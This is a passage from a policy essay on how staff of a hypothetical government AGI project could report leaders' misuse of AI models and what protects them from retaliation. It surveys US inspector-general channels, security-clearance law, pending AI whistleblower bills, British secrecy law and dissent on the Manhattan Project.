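The complaint did reach Congress, about three weeks late. But it needed an inspector general willing to tell Congress that it existed, and a House majority from the other party. The White House could also release the record of the call once the pressure grew. Politicians can quickly take up a story about a phone call, but few could have explained a complaint about a model's training data to voters within two weeks.

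Congress has since given inspectors general the sole authority within the executive branch to decide what is urgent. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* traces this change to the intelligence act for 2022. A DNI can no longer rely on Justice Department lawyers to overrule an inspector general on that point. In December 2022 Congress also dropped the requirement that the activity fall under the DNI's authority, so any federal intelligence activity now counts if it is a matter of national security.

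### Would misuse of a model be an urgent concern?

The activity still has to be an intelligence activity, and building an AI model isn't obviously one. Much would depend on who was using the model. If an intelligence agency used it to break into a legislator's email without a warrant, that would very probably qualify as a violation of law in the operation of an intelligence activity. If a political aide did the same with a model in an Energy Department laboratory, the Justice Department's 2019 reasoning would apply fairly well, since it would be a crime but arguably not an intelligence activity.

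An order to switch off the logs could count as a serious deficiency if the model handled intelligence. An order to train the next model to obey one official is the hardest case. The director could describe the engineers' objection as a difference of opinion about policy, since it concerns how the government should control its AI. The engineers might not be able to point to any law the training breaks or any harm it has done so far.

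Staff would have a better argument if the project had lied to Congress about the training. A requirement to report on AI systems could therefore widen what staff may report. Section 705 of the Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would require the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to tell the committees about any novel use of AI before an intelligence agency deploys it, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). If a DNI deliberately left a loyal model out of such a report, an engineer could report the omission itself as an urgent concern.

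Another section of the same bill could have the opposite effect, because it would define "intelligence" as only foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence. Its Republican supporters want this definition to keep agencies out of domestic matters, which is a reasonable aim. But a leader who used a model against domestic opponents might then argue that this wasn't intelligence and so couldn't be an urgent concern. An independent inspector general could reject that argument, but it would be safer for Congress to list particular kinds of AI misuse as urgent concerns, whether or not they are part of an intelligence activity.

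### The complaint against Tulsi Gabbard

A more recent complaint stalled at a different point. In mid-April 2025, an intelligence employee sent the inspector general's office a one-page complaint against Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI. It alleged that, for political reasons, officials had restricted the distribution of a highly classified report and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. Most of the dates come from Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter from the employee's lawyers that quotes the inspector general's account.

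The employee completed the submission on 21 May, with classified evidence that investigators had requested. On 4 June the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but could not determine whether they were credible. The employee learned this on 6 June and asked the same day for Gabbard's instructions on how to contact the committees.

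On 9 June Johnson received new evidence and found that the first allegation did not appear credible, while the second remained undetermined. The employee's lawyers say nobody told their client about this finding until the following February, although the statute requires notice within three days. Johnson's office accepted that the employee could still go to Congress, and its lawyer asked Gabbard's office for the instructions at least once a month but did not receive them.

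A new inspector general, Christopher Fox, obtained Gabbard's final approval on 30 January 2026 to send the complaint to Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. From 2 February, more than eight months after the employee had completed the complaint, members of the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the intelligence committees) could read a redacted copy, but they had to return it and could not take notes. On 24 February two senior Democrats, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, wrote to Gabbard that the employee still had no instructions. In the same letter, published by Warner's office as *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), they complained that the administration had cited executive privilege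 to withhold the intelligence report behind the complaint.

Gabbard denied hiding the complaint. According to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*, she argued that neither inspector general had found it credible, and that it had to stay in a safe because the employee had included highly sensitive information. The employee's lawyers replied that the original page contained no such information. Gabbard also told Fox that her office's acting general counsel had never informed her that she needed to provide instructions. According to PBS News' *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard*, Fox would not have judged the complaint urgent himself but respected Johnson's decision.

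The allegations may well have been wrong, but the delay is still worrying because the procedure let the person accused in a complaint hold it up, and no one could make her act. An AGI project's leader could likewise delay a complaint about a model, and the project might replace that model before legislators saw the complaint.

Congress may close this gap. Section 306 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would let employees contact the committees without instructions if the DNI or the CIA's director did not provide any within seven days. The committee approved the bill 14–3 in May 2026. Its chairman, Tom Cotton, supported the bill even though he had dismissed the complaint against Gabbard as an effort by the president's critics "to undermine policies that they don't like", as CBS News reported. The committee rejected Senator Ron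 Wyden's proposals for further whistleblower changes 9–8.

Section 306 had not become law by early December 2026. It would be a real improvement, but it doesn't amend the parallel statute under which NSA staff report through the Defense Department's inspector general, so they would have to know to use the intelligence community's inspector general instead. The section also doesn't tell employees how to hand over secrets safely when nobody has given them instructions, and an honest mistake could expose them to punishment. In July a House bill instead proposed giving the intelligence community's inspector general law-enforcement powers (Federal News Network, *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, 2026). Those powers would help only if the inspector general were independent, and *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025) found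 members of both parties worried about that independence.

### Britain's narrower routes

British staff could lawfully tell even fewer people. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, members of the intelligence services commit a crime if they disclose anything about their work without lawful authority, even if the disclosure does no damage. Ministers can extend this rule by written notice to other people whose work is connected with the services, presumably including an AGI project's engineers. Other officials and government contractors commit a crime only if the disclosure is damaging.

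The law has no public interest defence. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed this in 2002 in the case of David Shayler, a former MI5 officer. The judges reasoned partly that Shayler could have taken his concerns to other officials, such as an independent staff counsellor, the police or a minister. Staff may also give information to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance. This would help if an agency used a model to spy on people unlawfully, but probably not if it trained a model to be loyal to the prime minister.

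Parliament is much harder to reach than Congress. Ordinary members of parliament are not authorised recipients, even for their own constituents. The Intelligence and Security Committee hears secret evidence, but no statute gives staff a procedure for bringing complaints to it. The prime minister nominates the committee's members and can remove sensitive material from its reports. Britain's general whistleblower law also excludes staff of the intelligence services and the armed forces, and it doesn't protect anyone whose disclosure is a crime.

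In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended a public interest defence and an independent commissioner to investigate concerns that staff can't lawfully make public. Parliament passed the National Security Act in 2023 without adopting either. The commissioner would be especially valuable for an AGI project, because staff could report a prime minister's conduct to someone outside the government without risking a trial.

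### Would more recipients make the project less safe?

Project leaders would have good reasons to keep the list of recipients short. A foreign government could save years of work by stealing an AGI project's methods, and everyone who learns them is another person it could bribe or hack. Congress has had security failures. In 2018 James Wolfe, the Senate Intelligence Committee's former head of security, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. Even if nothing leaked, a false alarm could tie up the project's best engineers in interviews while a rival caught up.

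Most of this is a reason to choose recipients carefully, and the existing ones already have clearances, safes and secure rooms. They also don't need the most valuable secrets. An inspector general can investigate whether a model obeys illegal orders without a copy of its weights. The engineer can start with a single page that leaves out technical details, as the employee in the Gabbard case reportedly did. Very sensitive complaints seem to be rare. Fox wrote that only one earlier urgent concern, in 2020, had been so sensitive that someone had to carry it to Congress by hand.

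Espionage is a weaker objection to these channels than it first appears. A spy inside the project already has access to its secrets and would attract attention by filing a complaint. A foreign agent might make false accusations to disrupt the project, but an inspector general screens complaints before Congress acts on them, and the law doesn't protect people who knowingly lie. Unlike a refusal, a report doesn't stop the work. Closing the lawful channels could make leaks more likely, because an employee who sees serious misuse and has nowhere to report it may call a journalist.

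Leaders can still object more narrowly that nobody on a committee has access to the project's compartment, which is harder to answer. The Senate Intelligence Committee complained in its 2026 report that barriers between secret military and intelligence programmes impede its oversight of work in space. For some secret military programmes, the Pentagon briefs only the senior members of a few defence committees. If an AGI project worked this way, an engineer might find that the intelligence committees had never heard of it. Congress should therefore name the inspectors, legislators and technical staff who may receive any secret about the project, and give them access before anyone has a complaint.

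### What Congress can do with a secret

Legislators who receive a classified report can hold closed hearings, demand documents, question the project's director under oath and ask inspectors general to investigate. They can also cut the project's funding without explaining the decision to the public, because the intelligence bill comes with a classified schedule of spending that has the force of law. Any senator may read that schedule. Most of these powers need a majority, however. Warner and Himes belonged to the minority party, so when the administration withheld the report they wanted, they could protest by letter but couldn't issue a subpoena.

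Congress can sometimes publish secrets too. Each chamber has a procedure for releasing classified information even if the president objects. In 2018 the House Intelligence Committee used the House procedure to release a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, though Trump did not object. The Constitution also protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. A legislator who did the same with an AGI project's secrets could still lose a committee seat, and might reveal something actually dangerous.

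More cautious legislators can only hint at what they know. In 2011 Wyden warned that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but he couldn't explain why. A leak revealed the bulk collection of phone records two years later. Voters can do little with such a warning, and a similar hint about a loyal AI model would probably sound like science fiction.

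Secrecy can also keep legislators from understanding what they have heard. In 2003 the Bush administration told Senator Jay Rockefeller about a secret surveillance programme but did not allow him to consult his staff. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not properly evaluate the programme. An engineer's report about training data would be at least as hard to judge. Legislators without cleared experts of their own would probably have to ask the project's director what it meant.

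## What protects staff from retaliation?

A project director who learns who reported misuse can retaliate within days, while a congressional investigation can take months. Suppose an engineer tells an inspector general that colleagues are training the next model to obey one official. A week later, the director moves the engineer to routine maintenance, and then proposes to dismiss them for poor performance. Federal law forbids this if the report was the reason, but the engineer needs someone with the power to reverse it, and who has that power depends on who employs the engineer.

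### Where each worker takes a claim

Most civil servants start with the Office of Special Counsel. It investigates and can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal employment disputes, to undo the retaliation. If the Office closes the case or takes longer than 120 days, the employee can go to the Board without it.

The legal test is fairly generous to employees. The engineer has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment, and evidence that the director knew about the report and acted soon afterwards can be enough. The agency must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the report. Judges consider how good the agency's reasons were, how strong a motive the officials had to retaliate, and how the agency treated people who behaved similarly but reported nothing. That last comparison would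 be hard in a compartmentalised project, because the engineer may not know who else made the same mistakes.

An employee who wins a retaliation case can get their job back, along with lost pay, damages and legal costs. The agency pays with public money, so the director may lose nothing personally. The Board can remove a manager who retaliated or bar them from federal employment for up to five years, but it can fine them no more than $1,000.

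| Worker | Who investigates | Who decides | Access to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant outside intelligence | Office of Special Counsel | Merit Systems Protection Board | Can appeal the Board's decision |
| Soldier | Inspector general | Service secretary, through a board that corrects military records | Limited review of that decision |
| FBI employee | Justice Department | Justice Department, then the Merit Systems Protection Board | Can appeal the Board's decision |
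| Intelligence employee, or employee of an intelligence contractor | Agency's inspector general, then a panel of three inspectors general | Head of the agency | No general right |
| Other federal contractor's employee | Agency's inspector general | Head of the agency | Can sue the contractor if the agency refuses relief or takes more than 210 days |
| Employee of a company without a federal contract | Labor Department, under some industries' laws | Labor Department | Depends on the law |

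Soldiers and intelligence staff are the least protected. A commander accused of retaliation only has to show that they would probably have taken the same action without the report. For intelligence staff, the panel of inspectors general can recommend a remedy, but the head of the agency may reject it. An agency head who ordered the retaliation would have to admit it to accept the remedy.

Contractors' employees look better off, since they can put their case to a jury. But their main statute lets a contractor punish an employee for a report if a government official orders it to, as long as the order leaves the contractor no choice and the official has the authority to give it. In a state AGI project, a director with contractual power to remove people could give such an order. In 2026 the House took up a bill to strengthen these workers' rights (Congressional Record, *Expanding Whistleblower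 Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, 2026).

### Why a lost clearance is the hardest case

The director might be able to retaliate without dismissing the engineer, by telling the security office that the engineer has been copying documents. The office then suspends the engineer's clearance. The accusation may even be true, because someone who reports misuse has to collect evidence.

The main obstacle to challenging this is the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal convictions, some of which he had not disclosed, and a past drinking problem. It then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. The court held by five votes to three that the Board could not review the Navy's reasons for refusing the clearance. The Board could check whether the job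 needed a clearance, whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, and whether Egan could have moved to other work.

The court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might reveal secrets, and that outsiders are badly placed to make it. Agencies are also supposed to grant a clearance only when doing so is clearly consistent with national security, so they count any doubt against the employee. In a retaliation case, by contrast, doubt about the agency's motives usually helps the employee.

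In 2000 the Federal Circuit extended the rule from Egan's case to claims of whistleblower retaliation. In *Hesse v. Department of State*, it held that the Board could not hear an employee's claim that the department had suspended his clearance in retaliation for his disclosures. Congress has since forbidden agencies to take away a clearance as punishment for a protected disclosure. Employees can appeal within their agency and then to a panel of inspectors general, and can receive up to $300,000 in damages. But Congress did not let them take these claims to court, and the panel can't restore a clearance itself.

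Suspending an employee's security clearance can do great harm before anyone rules on the case. In January 2022 the FBI suspended the clearance of Marcus Allen, who analysed intelligence for the bureau. It questioned his loyalty because of material he had sent colleagues about the attack on the Capitol. Allen said he had been doing his job by passing on information that contradicted the official account. He went without pay for about 27 months. In 2024 the FBI restored his clearance and agreed to pay him for that time.

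Steve Friend, an FBI agent, lost his clearance after he objected to taking part in the arrest of a suspect in the Capitol attack. He thought the bureau was using excessive force and breaking its own rules. The FBI also accused him of copying documents without permission. People still disagree about whether Friend and Allen were whistleblowers or employees with political grievances. That disagreement is a good reason for someone independent to examine such cases, but neither of them could get a prompt independent decision.

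In May 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general warned that the department had given staff no proper way to challenge suspensions of more than a year, although the law required it to. FBI employees on unpaid suspension also needed the bureau's permission to take another job. The inspector general said officials could misuse this process to pressure people into resigning. Few engineers could live without a salary for two years, especially if every other employer who wanted their skills also required a clearance.

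Leaders can also revoke clearances in bulk. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard revoked those of 37 current and former officials on Trump's orders. She accused them of politicising intelligence, leaking it or mishandling it. Critics called the list political revenge. Gabbard did not need approval from anyone outside the executive branch.

### When leaders control the watchdogs

Almost everyone in the table who investigates or decides a claim works in the executive branch. They can protect an engineer from a vengeful manager, but they offer much less protection if the manager is acting for the president, who can replace the people hearing the claim.

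On 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those of the Defense and Energy departments, which would be likely to host an AGI project. Their dismissal emails cited "changing priorities". Trump said such removals were common and that some of the inspectors had not been doing their jobs. He had not given Congress the 30 days' notice or the detailed reasons for each dismissal that the law required.

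Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, because he could then give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The notice rule still gives Congress a month to react. But if a president ignores it and the court does not reinstate the inspector general, an engineer who has just filed a complaint may no longer have anyone in that office to act on it.

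Hegseth announced an overhaul of the military's inspectors general that September. He argued that people were using complaints as weapons and that long investigations were ruining good officers' careers. Those can be real problems, and faster investigations would also help honest complainants. But he also wanted to end anonymous complaints, which would expose soldiers to retaliation as soon as they reported a commander.

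Trump removed the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025, although the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Dellinger was then challenging the mass dismissal of recently hired federal workers. On 5 March, at his request, a member of the Board ordered the Agriculture Department to take back more than 5,000 people for 45 days. The same day, an appeals court allowed Dellinger's removal to take effect, and he soon dropped his lawsuit. Under new leadership, the Office closed complaints from other dismissed workers, although the law governing it had not changed.

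The Board has also gone long periods without enough members to decide appeals. It lacked a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 and built up a backlog of thousands of cases. In February 2025 Trump dismissed one of its three members, Cathy Harris, and another retired, which left the Board without a quorum again from the spring until October, when the Senate confirmed a new member. A president who wanted to deny an AGI project's staff a hearing might simply leave seats empty.

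Judges have largely accepted the president's power over these bodies. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a commentary by the Canary Institute, describes a Supreme Court decision of June 2026 as ending removal protections for agency officials. The administration argues that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, whom voters can hold responsible for how agencies behave. On this view, an official whom the president can't dismiss answers to nobody the public elected. This argument is serious in disputes over policy, but it is much weaker when the complaint is that the president is using an AI system to escape the voters' judgement, because the accused then controls the investigation.

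The administration has also narrowed who can use these bodies. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for the civil service, completed a rule that lets the government move an estimated 50,000 policy-related posts into a new category. People in those posts can't appeal to the Board if their agency dismisses them, and that agency, rather than the Office of Special Counsel, is to enforce their whistleblower protections. The administration argues that it is too hard to remove staff who perform badly or obstruct an elected president's policies. It also points out that the rule forbids dismissing people for their political loyalties.

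Critics, including federal employees' unions, reply that a ban on political dismissals achieves little if the agency accused of breaking it also enforces it. Their argument is the stronger one. An AGI project would have few purely routine jobs, and its leaders could plausibly describe most senior engineers as influencing policy. Political dismissals of those engineers would still be banned, but the engineers could no longer take a complaint to an independent body.

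Staff may also become less sure of what they are allowed to disclose. In 2026 the Trump administration drafted a non-disclosure agreement for every federal employee. It would cover "non-public, confidential, or proprietary information" as well as sensitive material from internal deliberations, as quoted in The UnPopulist's *Trump’s Unprecedented Government-Wide Gag Order Is Designed to Silence Whistleblowers* (2026). The draft describes signing as voluntary but says refusal may lead to dismissal. Governments have legitimate reasons to keep unfinished decisions private, because officials may stop giving frank advice if they expect to read it in the news.

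The UnPopulist acknowledges that the draft has exceptions for whistleblowing, but argues that it would frighten employees out of using them. Existing law requires federal non-disclosure agreements to state that whistleblower rights override them. That statement would help an engineer who consulted a lawyer, but someone who has just signed a document threatening dismissal may never consult one.

### What companies' employees could gain

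Company employees could make up most of a state AGI project's workforce, and their experience so far is discouraging. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), his refusal put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements. In June that year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared broke no law.

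*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives the example of a company that finds its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade, and misleads the public about its tests. It isn't clear that the company has broken any law, so an employee who told the government might have no protection. Staff who reported the loyal model would face the same gap, because it may also be legal to build.

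The most complete remedy proposed is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem they reported existed.

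Employees could go to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, any member of Congress, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to act, but the list does not include journalists. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the employer to federal court and ask for a jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. Employees who won would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay, and damages that include legal costs. Employers could not use contracts or compulsory arbitration to take these rights away.

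An engineer could use this bill to report the loyal model as a danger to national security, without having to identify a law it breaks. The director would answer that nobody has tried to misuse the model yet. That could be a strong defence, since Bullock and Arnold expect that reports of highly speculative harms would probably not qualify. The engineer would have a stronger case with test results showing that the model already carries out illegal orders.

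In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill. This gave the idea its best chance of becoming law, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but Grassley's original bill already covered independent contractors.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in the same month, covers the same workers and has similar recipients, remedies and access to court. But it defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law and omits the separate provisions on dangers and security weaknesses. The summary from Trahan's office also describes protection for people who report violations of federal AI law.

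The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *The Great American AI Act* (2026) may go further than its summary. It also protects disclosures and conduct that the civil servants' statute protects, including reports of substantial dangers to public health or safety and refusals to break a law, rule or regulation. Since the draft protects such conduct "with respect to" a supervisor, a company engineer could argue that it creates a right to refuse that supervisor's unlawful order. Courts might reject this argument, because the borrowed provisions were written for government staff and the rest of the draft's section is about reporting. If Congress wants company employees to have a right to refuse, it should say so directly.

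The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four others introduced on 23 July 2026, developed the draft's rules for advanced AI into a separate bill. It contains no whistleblower protection. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* finds this odd, because the bill would let members of the public report safety incidents confidentially to the Commerce Department. An engineer could therefore use the channel but would get no new protection if their employer found out.

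California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, or who respond to them, according to National Law Review. An engineer with an unrelated task may therefore not be covered. Covered employees may report breaches of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". The threshold for such a risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Under the state's labour code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, they can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and covered colleagues who can investigate. Employees can sue and ask a judge for temporary relief.

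These limits make SB 53 a poor fit for misuse by leaders. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape control. It doesn't cover a president using a model to blackmail a senator, because the model is under close human control. Other states' general whistleblower laws can help, and New York's protects some reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law.

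| Law or bill | Staff covered | What they may report | Outside recipients | Court | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers and security weaknesses | Regulators, law enforcement, attorney general and Congress | After 180 days | No recorded progress beyond committee |
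| Defence bill amendment | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Proposed, with the defence bill unfinished |
| Great American AI Act | Employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, and disclosures that civil servants may make | Regulators, law enforcement, attorney general and Congress | After 180 days | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Anyone may report incidents, without job protection | Commerce Department | No new right for staff | No recorded progress beyond committee |
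| California's SB 53 | Employees with certain safety duties | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act | State attorney general and federal authorities | Yes | In force |

Grassley's bill had not moved since its referral to a Senate committee in May 2025, according to a June 2026 update of Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) also shows no action on the House version after its referral. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed that bill in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had pressed for a committee session that month to amend it. No federal AI whistleblower law was in force in early December.

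### Would these laws reach a state project?

Grassley's bill and the Great American AI Act both define an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce who pays someone for work. The definition expressly includes contractors and subcontractors but doesn't mention government agencies, and the Supreme Court presumes that "person" in a federal statute excludes the government unless Congress indicates otherwise. So the bills would probably cover a company that runs a training centre for the Energy Department, but not the department itself. If nationalisation moved engineers onto the government's payroll, they would lose this protection.

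Even a contractor's engineer could have trouble if the department revoked their clearance, because the contractor could then dismiss them and say that it had no choice. A court could examine whether that was the true reason for the dismissal, but *Egan* would make it very hard to examine whether the department had a good reason to revoke the clearance. The bills protect only lawful acts, so the limits on who may receive classified information would still apply.

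The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains an advanced model. That would probably include a private contractor, but it is doubtful that it would include a federal agency. Like SB 53, the bill also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A director with a government lawyer's opinion that an activity was lawful would use it to argue that staff had nothing to report.

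SB 53 can't regulate a federal agency, and on some federal land California's newer employment laws don't bind contractors either. Its future is also uncertain, because the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws the Act targets. Retaliation isn't one of those three subjects, so California's job protection might survive. But SB 53 protects people who report breaches of its transparency rules, and that protection would mean little if those rules no longer applied.

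### Repairs

The most useful change would be to give every worker access to a federal court, because federal judges are the only people in this system whom a president can't dismiss. Congress could keep the Labor Department or an inspector general as a first stop, as Grassley's bill does, but let the employee take the case to court after a fixed time. It would also have to extend this right to civil servants, soldiers and intelligence staff, and arrange for a judge to examine secret evidence in private. Otherwise the government could still defeat an honest claim by refusing to produce the evidence.

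A court would be slow, and it would protect only what the statute covers. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, proposes extending protection to people who refuse orders they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state's AI law. It also proposes protecting people who help a colleague make a report. Both changes would suit a project where the person who has the evidence may not be the one willing to come forward.

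Congress could also create a watchdog that answers to it instead of the president. One model is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president can't remove them. Such a watchdog would protect staff better than another promise that the president will dismiss officials only for good reasons. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive functions. The watchdog could therefore investigate retaliation and report it to Congress, but it probably could not order a project to rehire an engineer.

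Reports from such a watchdog could still have an effect if Congress tied money to them, for example by making part of the project's budget depend on its director answering each finding within a month. A majority that supported the president might release the money anyway, so staff would still need to be able to go to court.

Clearances need a separate review. Congress could leave the executive branch to decide whether someone is a security risk, but let an independent judge decide whether officials revoked a clearance as punishment. If they did, the judge could award pay and damages and require a fresh decision by people outside the project. The government could still keep a suspected spy away from secrets. Presidents would probably object that even this intrudes on their authority, but in *Egan* the Supreme Court left some room for Congress to provide for review, and it is worth testing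 how much.

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends that judges grant temporary relief when there is reasonable cause to think an employer broke the law, and that an appeal should not suspend that relief. It also recommends presuming retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report. Grassley's bill already borrows an aviation law that lets the Labor Department order an employer to reinstate an employee before the case ends, although courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such orders.

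Interim reinstatement is especially valuable because an engineer who is still inside the project can notice the next unlawful order. But the engineer could be put back on the payroll without regaining access to the model, and project leaders would reasonably worry that someone with access could sabotage a training run. A compromise would be to move the engineer to an oversight team outside the director's control, in a role that doesn't allow them to damage the model. They would keep their clearance unless an independent reviewer found a specific danger.

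Staff may need money to bring a case as well as compensation after it. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 for an Anthropic engineer, with roughly half in shares or similar assets. They want statutes to expressly require employers to compensate people for lost equity. That would matter most while companies supplied the staff. For a government engineer on an ordinary salary, the larger problem would be paying a lawyer for several years before a judge awarded costs.

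A public fund could pay those lawyers, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative already offers defence grants. In a secret project the lawyers would need clearances too, which gives the executive branch another way to interfere. In March 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who has represented intelligence whistleblowers. A federal judge blocked the revocation, but not until that December. Congress should therefore fund lawyers who already have clearances, let staff choose among them without the project's approval, and give the lawyers the same independent review if the government tries to exclude them.

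## How often have insiders in secret programmes refused or spoken out?

A few scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, objected even though they had no inspector general to report to and no law to protect them. They were opposing a lawful wartime policy rather than misuse by a leader, so their experience isn't a perfect guide to what an AGI project's staff would do. The case is still relevant because advocates of a national AGI project often take the Manhattan Project as their model, and its managers were very good at containing dissent.

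### The Manhattan Project

Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that about 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak, and that many of them learned what they had been working on only when they heard about the bombing of Hiroshima on the radio. In August 1945 Life magazine guessed that a few dozen people had understood the whole project, and that perhaps a thousand more had known it involved atoms. Life's guess was probably too low, but even ten thousand would have been less than a tenth of the workforce.

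General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, enforced this ignorance with coloured badges. According to the Nuclear Museum, construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges and learned only what their jobs required, while top scientists wore white ones and generally knew that the goal was a bomb. Workers who didn't know about the bomb could hardly object to it. They were also easy to replace. The work continued even though roughly 17% of the workforce left in an average month, often because managers had fired them.

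The scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, knew what they were making. Their director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings where they could discuss one another's work. Yet Holdren's *Retrospective* names only one scientist who left the project on moral grounds, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat. Knowing the purpose of the work was not enough to make people refuse it, especially in a war that most of them wanted to win.

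Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany was not close to building a bomb, according to the introduction to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. Security officers had compiled a thick dossier that accused him of being a spy. They also forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, according to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about Pugwash, the disarmament movement he later helped to found. He told them instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so the people most likely to agree with his argument never heard it.

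The organised objections came from the project's laboratory in Chicago. In June 1945 seven scientists there, led by James Franck, wrote a report urging the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it against Japan. They warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race. Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, so he left it with an aide. It isn't clear that Stimson ever read it. Within days, four senior scientists advising the government, including Oppenheimer, concluded that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war.

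Leo Szilard, one of Franck's co-authors, had already tried to reach President Truman, but White House staff sent him to another politician. In July he wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which 69 colleagues also signed. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them.

Szilard gave the petition to Arthur Compton, the physicist responsible for the Chicago laboratory. Compton passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves did not send it to Stimson until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Groves thought this sort of meddling endangered the whole project. Because the petition could reach the president only through his office, he could block it with a delay of a week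 or two, without having to reject it or argue with it.

Groves was also looking for ways to act against its author, Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* reproduces a letter in which Groves asked Winston Churchill's science adviser, who had once employed Szilard, about a meeting. An official who controls both the security service and the channel to senior officials can delay a complaint while investigating the person who made it.

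Compton included a colleague's poll of 150 of the Chicago scientists with the petition. Only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily. The most popular choice, with 46%, was a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. That wording was so vague that an official could count these people as either supporters or opponents of bombing a city.

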